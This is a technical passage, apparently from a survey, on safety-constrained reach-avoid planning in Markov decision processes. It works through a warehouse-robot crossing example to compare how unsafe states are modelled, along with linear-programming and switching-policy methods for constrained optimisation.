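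Wisniewski and Bujorianu make a weaker assumption, that under the policy in question the process visits the living states infinitely often with probability zero. "Careful" satisfies this assumption, but "wait" does not. Under a stationary policy in a finite model, the process stops with probability one from every state if each living state has a path to G or U that the policy follows with positive probability. The probability of still being in L then shrinks at least geometrically, so the expected length of a run is finite.

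A designer can also make the assumption true by changing the model. If the state includes the charge left in a battery that lasts 100 steps, every run stops within 100 steps. The designer must then decide how to classify a flat battery. If it counts as failure, a robot that waits until its battery is empty has a failure probability of 1 instead of 0, so minimising failure no longer favours standing still.

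### Limits on each instant

Instead of limiting the failure probability of a whole run, one can limit the probability of being in an unsafe state at each time step:

$$\Pr(X_t \in U) \le d \quad \text{for every } t.$$

*Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (2019) studies limits of this form for processes without actions. The aim is to find the starting distributions from which the limits hold at all later times. The paper reduces the infinitely many conditions this requires to finitely many on the starting distribution.

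Mazumdar and colleagues object that a limit of this kind lets failure become certain. They attribute the notion of safety they criticise to El Chamie and colleagues, and consider a process with living states, a terminal unsafe set U and no target. In their proof, a process still in a living state enters U at each step with probability b, where b is between 0 and d. The probability of failing at exactly step t is then $(1-b)^{t-1}b$, and these probabilities add up to 1 over all t. With b = 0.05, the process survives t steps with probability $0.95^t$, which tends to 0 as t grows.

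The arithmetic is right, but failure is not eventually certain for every policy that meets the limit. It is certain if the risk at each step, given no earlier failure, stays above some positive constant. Suppose the robot becomes more careful over time and halves its risk at every step, from 0.05 to 0.025 to 0.0125 and so on. Its risk never exceeds 5 per cent and never reaches zero, yet it survives for ever with probability 0.90. The result also depends on there being no target. "Careful" carries a 5 per cent risk at every step while the robot is at the crossing, but the total failure probability is only 0.091, because the robot usually reaches the dock before taking many such steps.

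Omidi and colleagues assume that the process can never leave U, so being in U at time t is the same event as having failed by time t. A limit of d at every instant therefore caps the total failure probability at d, which is the opposite of what Mazumdar and colleagues conclude. The process with a constant risk of 0.05 per step exceeds a limit of d = 0.05 after two steps, when it is in U with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The argument by Mazumdar and colleagues works only if a failed run counts as unsafe at the step where it enters U and is left out of the count afterwards.

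The objection is strongest when the process can leave U again. If a robot makes endless rounds with an independent 5 per cent chance of straying into a forbidden aisle at each step, it meets the limit at every step but is certain to enter the aisle eventually.

### When there is no target

Some robots have no target to reach. If such a robot follows a stationary policy in a finite model, and has some chance of eventually entering U from every state outside it, its failure probability is 1 from every state. This probability is the same whether the robot fails after an hour or after ten years. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how fast the probability of survival shrinks.

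Let $Z(t, x)$ be the probability that a run from x has not entered U by time t. Looking one step ahead, as before, gives

$$Z(t+1, x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x) \sum_{y \in L} P(y \mid x, a)\, Z(t, y), \qquad Z(0, x) = 1 \text{ on } L.$$

Each extra step applies the same linear operation, which in a finite model is multiplication by the matrix Q. After many steps the largest eigenvalue λ of that matrix dominates, and

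$$Z(t, x) \approx c\,\varphi(x)\,\lambda^t,$$

where φ is the corresponding eigenvector and c is a constant. The eigenvalue lies between 0 and 1 and rates the policy as a whole, with values nearer 1 meaning slower decay. The eigenvector compares starting states under that policy.

For example, suppose a patrolling robot is either in an open hall or in a narrow aisle. From the hall, it stays with probability 0.9 and enters the aisle with probability 0.1. From the aisle, it returns to the hall with probability 0.3, stays with probability 0.35 and hits something with probability 0.35. Then

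$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.35 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = 0.95, \qquad \varphi = (1,\ 0.5).$$

The robot survives the first 10 steps with probability 0.64 if it starts in the hall and 0.32 if it starts in the aisle. For 100 steps, the probabilities are 0.0064 and 0.0032. Both tend to 0 as the number of steps grows, so the probability of surviving forever is 0 from either state, but the robot remains about twice as likely to survive a long finite run if it starts in the hall.

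For this approximation, Jang and colleagues assume that the process can get from any permitted state to any other before failing, and that λ is clearly larger in magnitude than all other eigenvalues (in the example, the other one is 0.3). In continuous spaces they also need a technical condition called compactness. A dock where the robot stays for good violates the first assumption. If the dock counts as a permitted state, λ is 1 for both "direct" and "careful", so the ordinary failure probability is more informative.

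Jang and colleagues learn λ and a version of φ for state-action pairs from recorded runs, without a model of the system. In simulated tasks, they use these learned values to constrain reinforcement learning, and they report reward and safety comparable to those of other recent methods. With a real robot arm preparing food, they use the values to select sufficiently safe actions from several candidates. Like the failure probability, the eigenvalue λ does not show whether the robot ever finishes its task, since a robot that parks safely for ever has λ = 1, the best possible value. The reinforcement learning tasks therefore rely on the reward to make the robot move.

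## Three ways to model what happens after an unsafe state is entered

The failure probability depends only on a run up to its first entry into G or U. At the crossing it is 0.2 for "direct" and 0.091 for "careful", whether a collision destroys the robot, jams it in the aisle or delays it by a minute. What happens afterwards starts to matter when the designer adds up costs along the run, or gives credit for an arrival that comes after a collision. Papers on reach-avoid problems use three models:

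- Terminal: the process stops when it enters U, so no later reward or cost counts. This describes a robot that a collision destroys, or a simulation that restarts after every crash.
- Absorbing but not terminal: the process stays in U for ever while time goes on, so every further step there adds to the cost. This describes a system locked in a failed state, such as a plant that has shut itself down and loses money every hour.
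- Non-absorbing: the process may leave U and still reach the target. This describes a car that briefly exceeds the speed limit, or a heated room that gets too cold for ten minutes.

In the running example, the three models differ only in the row for u. In the terminal model there is no such row, because the run ends there. In the absorbing model u leads back to u with probability 1. In the non-absorbing model the robot gets to the dock with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise stays at u. (If U contains many states, "absorbing" means that the process can't leave the set, though it may still move around inside it.)

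### What a charge for each unsafe step adds up to

Suppose the designer charges 1 for every counted step in U and wants to read the failure probability off the result.

This is easy in the terminal model. A failed run scores 1 once and any other run scores 0, so the expected undiscounted total is the failure probability. Mazumdar and colleagues use this model, but write the total with the risk charge κ from the previous section, which is applied in advance for each action.

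The two penalty methods give the same total on average but can differ on individual runs. A robot that edges forward three times and then docks without hitting anyone accumulates 0.15 in risk penalties, while one that collides on its first attempt accumulates only 0.05. Applying a penalty of 1 on actual entry has the practical advantage of not requiring the 0.05 risk to be known beforehand.

In the absorbing model the same charge gives an infinite expected total for both actions, because a failed run pays 1 at every step for ever. The long-run average still works, and the proof that Omidi and colleagues give is short. Since their process can't leave U, being in U at step k again means having entered U by step k, so the expected share of the first N steps that it spends in U is

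$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \mathbf{1}_U(X_k)\Big] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \Pr(\tau_U \le k).$$

As k grows, $\Pr(\tau_U \le k)$ rises towards $\Pr(\tau_U < \infty)$. When a sequence converges, the averages of its first N terms converge to the same limit, so

$$\lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \mathbf{1}_U(X_k)\Big] = \Pr(\tau_U < \infty).$$

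If G is also absorbing, a run can't enter U after reaching G, so the right-hand side is the failure probability. The same argument with G in place of U gives the success probability. The proof also holds for non-stationary policies.

For "careful", the total and the average develop like this:

| Steps N | Expected total charge | Average per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 8.93 | 0.0893 |
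| 1,000 | 90.7 | 0.0907 |

The total grows without limit, by about 0.091 per step, and the average settles at 1/11.

A long-run average does not reflect anything that lasts only a finite number of steps. A robot that docks after ten steps has the same average as one that docks after ten thousand, because both then stay at the dock forever. A designer who cares about the length of the trip has to measure it separately.

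In the non-absorbing model, the total is again finite, but it measures time spent in U. A robot that collides spends two steps at u on average, so the expected number of steps in U is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for "direct" and 2 × 0.091 = 0.182 for "careful". With either action, the robot eventually reaches the dock with probability 1.

Suppose this total must not exceed 0.1. If it is a failure probability, "careful" meets the limit with 0.091. If it is a count of steps, no policy that uses only "direct" and "careful" can meet the limit, because the count is twice the failure probability for every such policy and so is at least 0.182. A program that solves the constrained problem would then report that no solution exists, even though the robot drives no worse than before.

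Here the designer could correct the limit by doubling it to 0.2. But no single factor works once some failures last longer than others, as with the penalty k in the background section.

The expected number of entries into U is closer to the failure probability than the expected number of steps in U, but it can still be larger. Suppose staff put the robot back at the crossing after a collision instead of taking it to the dock. Under "careful" it collides at least once with probability 0.091. The expected number of collisions is 0.1, since it may collide again, and the expected number of steps in U is 0.2. The expected number of steps is always at least the expected number of entries, which is always at least the probability of entering U. A limit on either count therefore guarantees the same limit on the probability, but it may rule out policies whose failure probability is within that limit.

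For the original crossing, the comparison looks like this, with the value for "direct" first and for "careful" second:

| Quantity | Terminal | Absorbing | Non-absorbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of entering U before G | 0.2 / 0.091 | 0.2 / 0.091 | 0.2 / 0.091 |
| Expected number of steps in U | 0.2 / 0.091 | infinite / infinite | 0.4 / 0.182 |
| Long-run share of steps in U | none, since the run stops | 0.2 / 0.091 | 0 / 0 |
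| Probability of ever reaching G | 0.8 / 0.909 | 0.8 / 0.909 | 1 / 1 |

The long-run share is 0 in the non-absorbing model because the robot always ends up at the dock. For a robot that patrols forever, it would be the fraction of its working life spent in U. The designer may want to limit this fraction, but it differs from the probability of ever entering U.

### Averages when the robot can wait

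The link between long-run averages and reaching a set goes back to *On reachability of Markov chains* (Ávila and Junca, 2018). Unlike the total reward that Chatterjee and colleagues use, the average does not require every run to finish. A robot that parks forever spends no time at the dock or at u, so both averages are correctly 0.

Averages also remove an ambiguity from the previous section, where the equation for the best success probability had infinitely many solutions once the robot could wait. In the average-reward version, v(x) is the best long-run average from x, with a reward of 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, and there is a second unknown function h, which accounts for reward gained or lost before the process settles down. The equations are

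$$v(x) = \max_a \sum_y P(y \mid x, a)\, v(y),$$

$$v(x) + h(x) = \max_a \Big[r(x, a) + \sum_y P(y \mid x, a)\, h(y)\Big].$$

The top equation is the same as before, and at the crossing every v(s) ≥ 10/11 satisfies it. If v(s) is above 10/11, "wait" is the only action that attains the maximum. Waiting earns nothing and leads back to s, so the bottom equation becomes v(s) + h(s) = 0 + h(s), which forces v(s) = 0, a contradiction. The only solution left is v(s) = 10/11, where the bottom equation also breaks the tie in favour of "careful", the action that gets the robot to the dock.

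This works only if the maximum in the bottom equation is taken over the actions that attain the maximum in the top one. Ávila and Junca take it over all actions. Then v(s) = 1, with h(s) = −1 and h = 0 elsewhere, is also a solution, because "wait" can satisfy the top equation while "direct" satisfies the bottom one. The slip doesn't affect their linear program for computing v, which finds the smallest v that satisfies the corresponding inequalities.

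### Whether an arrival after a failure counts

The last row of the comparison is where two groups of researchers part ways. Ávila and Junca study two problems. In one, they maximise the probability of reaching the target before the unsafe set, and call the unsafe set a "cemetery", since nothing that happens after it matters. In the other, the process carries on after an unsafe state, and they solve

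$$\max_\pi\ \Pr(\tau_G < \infty) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\tau_U < \infty) \le \varepsilon.$$

A run that passes through U on its way to the target counts against the limit here, but it also counts as a success. Omidi and colleagues use the same limit and maximise $\Pr(\tau_G < \tau_U)$ instead, so a run that has been through U earns nothing however it ends. The two objectives differ by exactly the runs that fail first and arrive later:

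$$\Pr(\tau_G < \infty) = \Pr(\tau_G < \tau_U) + \Pr(\tau_U < \tau_G < \infty).$$

Omidi and colleagues first describe the two problems as equivalent apart from superficial differences, and later add the condition that U is absorbing. This condition is enough because a run that enters U can then never be in G afterwards, so the last term is 0.

Without that condition, the difference can change what the robot does. For example, suppose a robot at a junction has two routes to the dock. The long route gets it there with probability 0.6; otherwise, a shutter traps it harmlessly for ever. The short cut always gets it there but goes through an aisle reserved for pedestrians, which is the unsafe set. The limit ε is 0.1.

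With Ávila and Junca's objective, the robot does best by taking the short cut one time in ten, which uses its whole allowance of unsafe runs and gives an arrival probability of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. With Omidi and colleagues' objective, every run that uses the short cut counts as a failure, so the robot always takes the long way round, using none of the allowance and succeeding with probability 0.6.

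Either objective can be correct, depending on what counts as a successful delivery. If the customer only cares whether the parcel arrives, and driving through the aisle is tolerable when rare, the relevant number is 0.64. If driving through the aisle makes the delivery a failure, it is 0.6. Problems arise when a designer intends one meaning but uses the formula for the other.

The word "absorbing" is also used in two ways in this literature. It can be a claim that a failed system really stays failed, or a device for calculation. For their cemetery problem, Ávila and Junca take an arbitrary process, replace all transitions out of G and U with transitions that stay there, and prove that the probability of reaching G in the altered process equals the probability of reaching G before U in the original. This replacement doesn't change the success and failure probabilities, which depend only on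 the run until it first enters G or U, but it can change any quantity that depends on later steps. At the junction, a robot that takes the short cut one time in ten delivers 64 per cent of its parcels, but the figure calculated from the altered process is 54 per cent.

### Recording the first visit

If the process can leave the unsafe set U, the current state no longer shows whether the run has already failed. Ávila and Junca use a five-state example to show why the controller may need to know this. Each state is equally likely to be the starting state. State 4 is the target, states 1 and 2 are unsafe, and the probability of visiting the unsafe set must not exceed 0.5. Runs that start in 1 or 2 have already visited it, which contributes 0.4 to that probability. Runs that start in 4 or 5 never visit it.

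That leaves 0.1 for runs that start in state 3. From there, one action leads to the unsafe state 2, from which the controller can reach the target with certainty, while the other makes reaching the target less than certain. To stay within the limit, a run that starts in 3 may go through 2 with probability at most 0.5. A run that starts in 1 also passes through 3, but it has already been in the unsafe set, so sending it through 2 uses none of the 0.1. The best controller therefore chooses its action in state 3 based on where the run has been, which a stationary policy can't do.

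The remedy is to add the extra bit mentioned in the background section, so that each state x becomes a pair (x, 0) or (x, 1). The bit changes from 0 to 1 when the process enters U and never changes back. The process otherwise moves as before. At the non-absorbing crossing, a run under "careful" ends in (g, 0) with probability 0.909 and in (g, 1) with probability 0.091.

U is still not absorbing, but the set of all pairs with bit 1 is. The proof about long-run averages therefore applies to that set, so the expected long-run share of steps with bit 1 equals the probability of ever entering U. If the only penalty is 1 when the bit changes, the expected total penalty also equals this probability. Rewarding only (g, 0) gives the probability of reaching the target before U, while rewarding both (g, 0) and (g, 1) gives the probability of reaching the target at all.

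In the model of Omidi and colleagues, an absorbing U does the remembering instead. (Their policies do carry a yes-or-no marker, but it records whether the controller has switched from one stationary policy to another, not whether the run has failed.)

To solve the constrained problem, Ávila and Junca put a price λ on failure. The controller receives 1 per step at the target and pays λ per step with bit 1, and they look at the long-run average. At the junction, the short cut is then worth 1 − λ and the long way round 0.6. Below λ = 0.4 the controller always takes the short cut, and above it never does. At λ = 0.4 it is indifferent, and the limit decides how often it may take the short cut. The general recipe is to minimise over λ the quantity

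$$\lambda\varepsilon + \max_\pi \big[\Pr(\tau_G < \infty) - \lambda \Pr(\tau_U < \infty)\big],$$

which here is 0.1λ + max{1 − λ, 0.6}. Its minimum lies at λ = 0.4 and equals 0.64, the value found directly. They prove that the two values agree whenever there are finitely many states and actions, and turn the problem into a linear program, although, as the counterexample of Omidi and colleagues shows, the stationary policy read off from that program is not always optimal.

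### After the first failure, no reason for care

A limit on $\Pr(\tau_U < \infty)$ concerns only the first entry into U. Once the bit recording that entry is 1, further visits affect neither the constraint nor the penalty, so a controller that observes the bit has no incentive to avoid U again.

A simulation by Ávila and Junca shows the effect. An object crosses a grid of 100 by 20 cells in a north-west wind, and the unsafe set consists of scattered obstacles. They drew 500 runs under the optimal policies and coloured the paths red before the first hit and blue after it. The blue paths no longer avoid the obstacles because, as Ávila and Junca remark, the object has already hit one.

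This might be sensible for a vehicle whose hull is already ruined, but it is alarming for the warehouse robot. Suppose staff put the robot back at the crossing after a collision, and we look for the policy with the shortest average trip that keeps the probability of a first collision to at most 0.1. Until it has hit somebody, the robot has to edge forward ("careful") almost every time. After a collision it switches to driving straight over ("direct"), because from the crossing this takes 1.75 steps on average to reach the dock, including any further collisions, against 2.2 for "careful". Its chance of hitting somebody else before it docks is then 0.2 instead of 0.091. The policy still meets the limit, which applies only to the first collision.

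The designer can fix this by also limiting or penalizing what happens after the first collision. The expected number of collisions is 0.114 if the robot edges forward until its first collision and then drives straight over, but 0.1 if it edges forward throughout. A limit of 0.1 on the expected number therefore prevents the robot from switching to driving straight over after a collision. The designer can limit both the probability of any collision and the expected number of collisions. If the second collision should weigh more than the first, the designer can replace the bit with a counter, though each extra value of the counter adds another copy of the state space.

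### Choosing between the models

The terminal model is the simplest to calculate with. Each run scores 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, so the failure probability is the expected score, and the designer doesn't have to model how the system behaves after failure. Most simulators also work this way. However, all failures count equally. A scratched bumper and an injured worker both end the run with a score of 1, and if the designer gives them different weights, the expected score measures damage instead of the probability of failure. Stopping the run also cuts off all later rewards and penalties, which can make an early failure look better or worse than it is.

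The absorbing model keeps every run infinitely long, which suits the theory of long-run averages, and the state shows whether the run has failed. The model is easy to confuse with a stronger assumption that *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* calls "absorption". Under that assumption, there is a known set of states from which the target cannot be reached, and every policy brings the process into either that set or the target with probability one. This rules out waiting forever, but an absorbing U alone still allows it. For instance, the ship in Omidi and colleagues' simulation can never leave the island it runs into, but it can also anchor safely in shallow water and stay there.

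The paper describes its assumption as restrictive. The upper bounds are correct without it, but it is needed for them to converge and for the algorithm to stop. No general algorithm can check whether the assumption holds for systems with continuous states, even in the special case of programs that make random choices.

Absorption is a realistic assumption for crashes. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, assume that the system can never leave an unsafe state, because failures such as collisions in robot navigation are irreversible. They want to measure how well a trained controller handles tasks it has not seen, such as driving a car to a goal that has moved. They use successful example runs to train a function whose value should fall steadily on the way to the goal, stay at or above zero in safe states and be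 negative in unsafe ones. They then run the controller on new tasks and report the percentage of states that violate these conditions.

The assumption about what happens after an unsafe state affects the percentage of violations but not whether a run succeeds, since a successful run must reach the goal without entering an unsafe state first. Subramanian and colleagues write that a run ends immediately when it enters an unsafe state, which is the terminal model, but in the scoring they count every step after the first unsafe state as a violation, which is the absorbing model. Suppose a recording has 100 states and the car crashes at the 11th, with no earlier violations. Counting to the end gives about 90 per cent violations, while stopping at the crash gives 1 state in 11, or 9 per cent. A controller that never crashes but breaks a condition in 20 per cent of its states would therefore rank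 above the crashing car if violations are counted to the end, but below it if counting stops at the crash.

Counting to the end gives the more sensible order in that case, but not in general. A car that crashes at the 91st state gets only about 10 per cent and again ranks above the one that never crashes. The score mixes how often a controller fails with how early it fails. Their systems have no randomness, so no failure probability is involved, but any percentage of steps computed from random runs of limited length would mix the two in the same way.

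Treating U as absorbing is wrong for a speed limit or a room temperature, and the error isn't always conservative. The model counts every run as failed from its first violation onward, so it can't distinguish a controller that returns to the speed limit within a second from one that keeps speeding for an hour. A non-absorbing model can distinguish them, and it suits cases where damage grows with exposure, as with heat or radiation, because the expected time in U is then close to what the designer wants to limit.

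In return, the designer has more to decide: whether a late arrival counts, whether the limit applies to the first entry, all entries or the time spent in the unsafe set, and how the system behaves after a failure. The last decision is often the hardest. Ávila and Junca let the object move after a hit as it did before, which is reasonable for a car that breaks the speed limit but doubtful for a robot that bends an axle. The designer can instead use the bit to give the pairs with bit 1 their own transition probabilities, but this requires finding out how a damaged robot drives.

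## How the treatment of unsafe states changes the best constrained policy

The constrained problem is simplest in the terminal model. Let τ be the step at which the run enters G or U. The controller then has to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} r(X_t, A_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\tau_U < \tau_G) \le p.$$

The reward can be any quantity the designer wants to add up before the run ends. A reward of −1 per step favours short runs. To maximise the success probability, the designer sets the reward for each action to its probability of entering G on the next step.

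Papers differ on which starting states the limit has to protect. Mazumdar and colleagues apply it to one given starting state, and Wisniewski and Bujorianu apply it to every living state. Omidi and colleagues allow a random starting state and limit the average failure probability, so the limit can hold even when some starting states exceed it. For example, if half of the trips start at the crossing with a failure probability of 0.091 and the other half start somewhere with no risk, the average is about 0.045. This satisfies a limit of 0.05, although the crossing itself is not p-safe.

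When risk is limited, solving the Bellman equation for the reward alone no longer gives the best policy, because that equation picks the best action in each state separately. The best action in one state now depends on how much of the allowed risk the policy uses in the others.

### A linear program over expected visits

The usual way round this is to ask how often the robot should use each action, and to work out the policy afterwards. The occupation measure m(x, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in living state x before the run ends:

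$$m(x, a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \mathbf{1}\{X_t = x,\ A_t = a\}\Big].$$

These numbers have to fit together, because a robot can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. Wisniewski and Bujorianu use a bookkeeping identity for this, called the evolution equation. Let μ(y) be the probability that the run starts in state y and e(y) the probability that it ends there. Then

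$$e(y) = \mu(y) + \sum_{x \in L}\sum_a m(x, a)\,P(y \mid x, a) - \sum_a m(y, a),$$

or in words, endings equal starts plus arrivals minus departures.

Both constraints of the program follow from this identity. No run ends in a living state, so e(y) = 0 there, and departures must equal starts plus arrivals. No run starts in or departs from an unsafe state, so e(y) is just the expected number of arrivals. Adding these up over U gives the failure probability, which is the sum of m(x, a) times the one-step risk κ(x, a). The complete program is

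$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{m}\quad & \sum_{x \in L}\sum_a m(x,a)\, r(x,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a m(y,a) = \mu(y) + \sum_{x \in L}\sum_a m(x,a)\,P(y \mid x,a) \quad \text{for each } y \in L, \\
& \sum_{x \in L}\sum_a m(x,a)\,\kappa(x,a) \le p, \\
& m(x,a) \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The objective and all the constraints are linear in m, so standard software can solve the program even with many thousands of unknowns. The solution gives a stationary policy. In each state, the robot chooses an action with a probability equal to that action's share of the expected visits:

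$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{m(x,a)}{\sum_b m(x,b)}.$$

In a state with no expected visits, any action will do.

### The crossing with a limit of 0.1

Take the running example without "wait", a cost of 1 per step and p = 0.1. Let d and c be the expected number of times the robot uses "direct" and "careful". Only "careful" can leave the robot at the crossing, so the balance condition is

$$d + c = 1 + 0.45\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d = 1 - 0.55\,c.$$

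The failure probability is 0.2d + 0.05c = 0.2 − 0.06c, and the expected length of the trip is d + c = 1 + 0.45c. Using "careful" more often lowers the risk but lengthens the trip, so the robot should use it just often enough to meet the limit. That gives c = 5/3 ≈ 1.667 and d = 1/12 ≈ 0.083, with an expected trip of 1.75 steps. Whenever the robot is at the crossing, it chooses "direct" with probability (1/12)/1.75 = 1/21 ≈ 0.048.

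Other limits give different mixtures:

| Limit p | Expected uses of "direct" | Expected uses of "careful" | Expected steps | Probability of "direct" at each visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or more | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.542 | 0.833 | 1.375 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 1.667 | 1.75 | 0.048 |
| 1/11 ≈ 0.091 | 0 | 1.818 | 1.818 | 0 |

Below 1/11 the program has no solution.

Without randomising, the robot can't use its full risk allowance. Always driving straight over exceeds the limit, while always edging forward takes 1.818 steps on average and leaves some of the allowance unused. One of Wisniewski and Bujorianu's algorithms searches only deterministic stationary policies that meet the limit, so at the crossing it would return the policy of always edging forward. A policy that can change with time does slightly better. If the robot edges forward up to four times and then drives straight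 over, it needs 1.785 steps on average and has a failure probability of 0.095. If it switches after three attempts, the failure probability is 0.1008, just over the limit.

Larger problems still need little randomising. If a linear program of this kind has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region. At a corner, m has at most one positive entry per visited living state, plus one more for the limit. Each visited state needs at least one positive entry, so at most one state can have two. A robot crossing a floor of 1,000 cells under a single limit therefore needs to randomise in at most one cell.

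Ávila and Junca's method of penalizing failure gives the same optimum. At the crossing, the right penalty is 7.5 steps per collision. "Direct" then has a penalized total of 1 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 2.5 steps, and "careful" has 1.818 + 7.5 × 0.091 = 2.5. Subtracting the penalty for the allowed risk, 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.75, from this total gives the constrained optimum of 1.75.

Wisniewski and Bujorianu give a proof that the best Lagrange multipliers always recover the constrained optimum, a property called "no duality gap". The proof uses a separate multiplier for each starting state, but one step moves the multipliers inside the sum over later visits, which is correct only if they are all equal. With one starting state there is only one multiplier, and the result follows from standard linear programming theory.

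### Why a stationary policy is enough when every run stops

A policy could use the whole history, but nothing is lost by including only expected visits in the program. For any history-dependent policy with expected visits m, we can build a stationary policy that chooses each action in proportion to m. Then m satisfies the balance conditions for the stationary policy. If that policy is sure to stop, those conditions have only one solution, so both policies have the same expected visits, and therefore the same expected reward and failure probability.

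At the crossing, for instance, the robot could choose at random once, at the start of the trip. With probability 1/12 it drives straight over ("direct"), and otherwise it edges forward ("careful") until the run ends. This policy needs memory because the robot has to stick to its initial choice. On average, it uses "direct" 1/12 times and "careful" 11/12 × 1.818 = 5/3 times per run, the same as the stationary policy that chooses "direct" with probability 1/21.

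The argument needs finite visit counts and a balance condition with a single solution. Xuan and Wang (2025) note in *How hard is it to solve constrained sc-LTL planning problems?* that such results typically rely on a discount factor or on structural assumptions, such as guaranteed absorption and a single target set.

### When the run continues after a collision

If u is not terminal, the program also has to count the steps spent in u. In the non-absorbing version of the example, the expected number of these steps, m(u), is twice the failure probability, or 0.4d + 0.1c.

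Suppose each step at u costs as much as five steps of driving, because staff have to come and free the robot. The expected cost of a trip is then d + c + 5m(u) = 3d + 1.5c = 3 − 0.15c. This falls as c rises, so the robot should always edge forward. Its failure probability is then 0.091, so the limit of 0.1 no longer affects the choice. In the terminal model with the same limit, the best policy drives straight over with probability 1/21, because the expected cost doesn't include the time spent waiting for staff.

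In the absorbing model, m(u) is infinite for a robot that has to leave the crossing, so a program that counts visits to u has no solution.

### When the robot can wait

The same difficulty arises at the crossing if the robot can wait there. Waiting leads from s back to s, so its expected number of uses appears on both sides of the balance condition and cancels, leaving the requirement d + 0.55c = 1 unchanged. With p = 0.05, the program then has no solution. A robot that waits forever would meet the limit, but the program excludes this policy because the balance condition assumes that every run ends.

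Suppose the designer wants to maximise the success probability while keeping the failure probability at or below p = 0.05. Every stationary policy that ever moves fails with probability at least 0.091, so the only stationary policy within the limit is to wait for ever, which succeeds with probability 0.

A robot with a clock can do much better by edging forward once and, if it is still at the crossing afterwards, waiting forever. It succeeds with probability 0.5, fails with probability 0.05 and stays parked with probability 0.45. No policy within the limit does better, because "careful" adds ten times as much to the success probability as to the failure probability, while "direct" adds only four times as much.

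The robot can get the same result by choosing at random once, at the start. With probability 0.55 it edges forward until it gets away, and otherwise it never moves. Its success probability is 0.55 × 0.909 = 0.5 and its failure probability is 0.55 × 0.091 = 0.05.

The lottery is the worse policy for someone walking past the robot. If the draw selects "go", the probability of a collision is 0.091, nearly twice the limit, because the lottery meets the limit only on average over the draw. With a single attempt, the risk is 0.05 before the attempt and 0 after it.

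### A gap that can come arbitrarily close to one

Omidi and colleagues formalize this difficulty as a theorem. In their example, the process can stay where it is or attempt to move. An attempt leaves it in place with probability 0.9. If the process does move, it enters the unsafe set with probability β and the target with probability 1 − β. As at the crossing, every stationary policy that ever attempts to move therefore has the same failure probability, here β.

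They then set the limit at β(1 − β), slightly below β. The only stationary policy within this limit never moves, so it never succeeds. A lottery that moves with probability 1 − β and otherwise stays put for good fails with probability β(1 − β), which meets the limit. It succeeds with probability (1 − β)², which approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

The size of the gap depends on a very small difference in the limit. For a gap of 0.99, β has to be about 0.00501, and the limit is about 0.00499. If the designer raised the limit by 0.00003, a stationary policy that always moves would be allowed and would succeed with probability 0.995. Many designers would accept that increase if they knew about it. But a program that searches only stationary policies under the original limit returns a policy that keeps the robot parked, and its output doesn't show that a slightly higher limit would allow the robot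 to succeed.

Omidi and colleagues use a classical result to note that a policy that depends only on the current state and the time can also replace the lottery. Under such a policy, the robot at the crossing edges forward with probability 0.55 at the first step, 0.355 at the second, 0.198 at the third and 0.100 at the fourth. The probability falls because the longer the robot has been at the crossing, the more likely it is to have drawn "never move" in the original lottery.

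### Switching once between two policies

To find the best policy in general, Omidi and colleagues use a linear program with two sets of unknowns. They assume that G and U are absorbing. The unknown z(x, a) is the long-run share of steps that the process spends in state x taking action a. The unknown m(x, a) plays the part of the expected visits before the run settles down. With all sums over the whole state space, the program maximises the total share of z in G subject to

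$$\sum_a z(y,a) = \sum_{x,a} z(x,a)\,P(y \mid x,a),$$

$$\sum_a z(y,a) + \sum_a m(y,a) = \mu(y) + \sum_{x,a} m(x,a)\,P(y \mid x,a),$$

$$\sum_{x \notin U}\sum_a z(x,a) \ge 1 - p,$$

where the equalities hold for every state y and no unknown is negative. The top line ensures that the long-run shares can persist. The middle line is the earlier balance condition with an extra term for runs that settle in y for good. The last line is the safety limit.

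At the crossing, the top line forces z to be 0 for "direct" and "careful", because the robot can't keep using them for ever. The middle line gives

$$z(g) = 0.8\,d + 0.5\,c, \qquad z(u) = 0.2\,d + 0.05\,c, \qquad z(s, \text{wait}) = 1 - d - 0.55\,c.$$

With p = 0.05, the optimum is c = 1 and d = 0. The long-run shares are then 0.5 at the dock, 0.05 at u and 0.45 waiting at the crossing, the same three probabilities as before.

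A stationary policy based on z would always wait at s, since waiting has the whole long-run share there. One based on m would always edge forward and break the limit. Omidi and colleagues adapt a construction by Krass and Vrieze that uses both. The controller starts with the policy based on m and switches permanently to the one based on z. At each visit to a state x, before choosing an action, it switches with probability

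$$\frac{z(x)}{z(x) + m(x)},$$

where z(x) and m(x) are the totals over actions. At the crossing this is 0.45/1.45 ≈ 0.31. The robot then edges forward once on average, which gives a success probability of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.05.

This switching policy is provably optimal whenever the program has a solution. The controller only has to remember whether it has switched. When the safety limit isn't binding, a stationary policy is optimal and no switch is needed.

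### Six states and a boat

Omidi and colleagues test the construction on a process with six states and three actions, one of which leaves the state unchanged. They set the safety level, the minimum required probability of never entering the unsafe set, at 0.85.

| Policy | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Switching policy | 0.5369 | 0.15 |
| Only the policy used after the switch | 0.3832 | 0.0426 |
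| Only the policy used before the switch | 0.5905 | 0.1875 |

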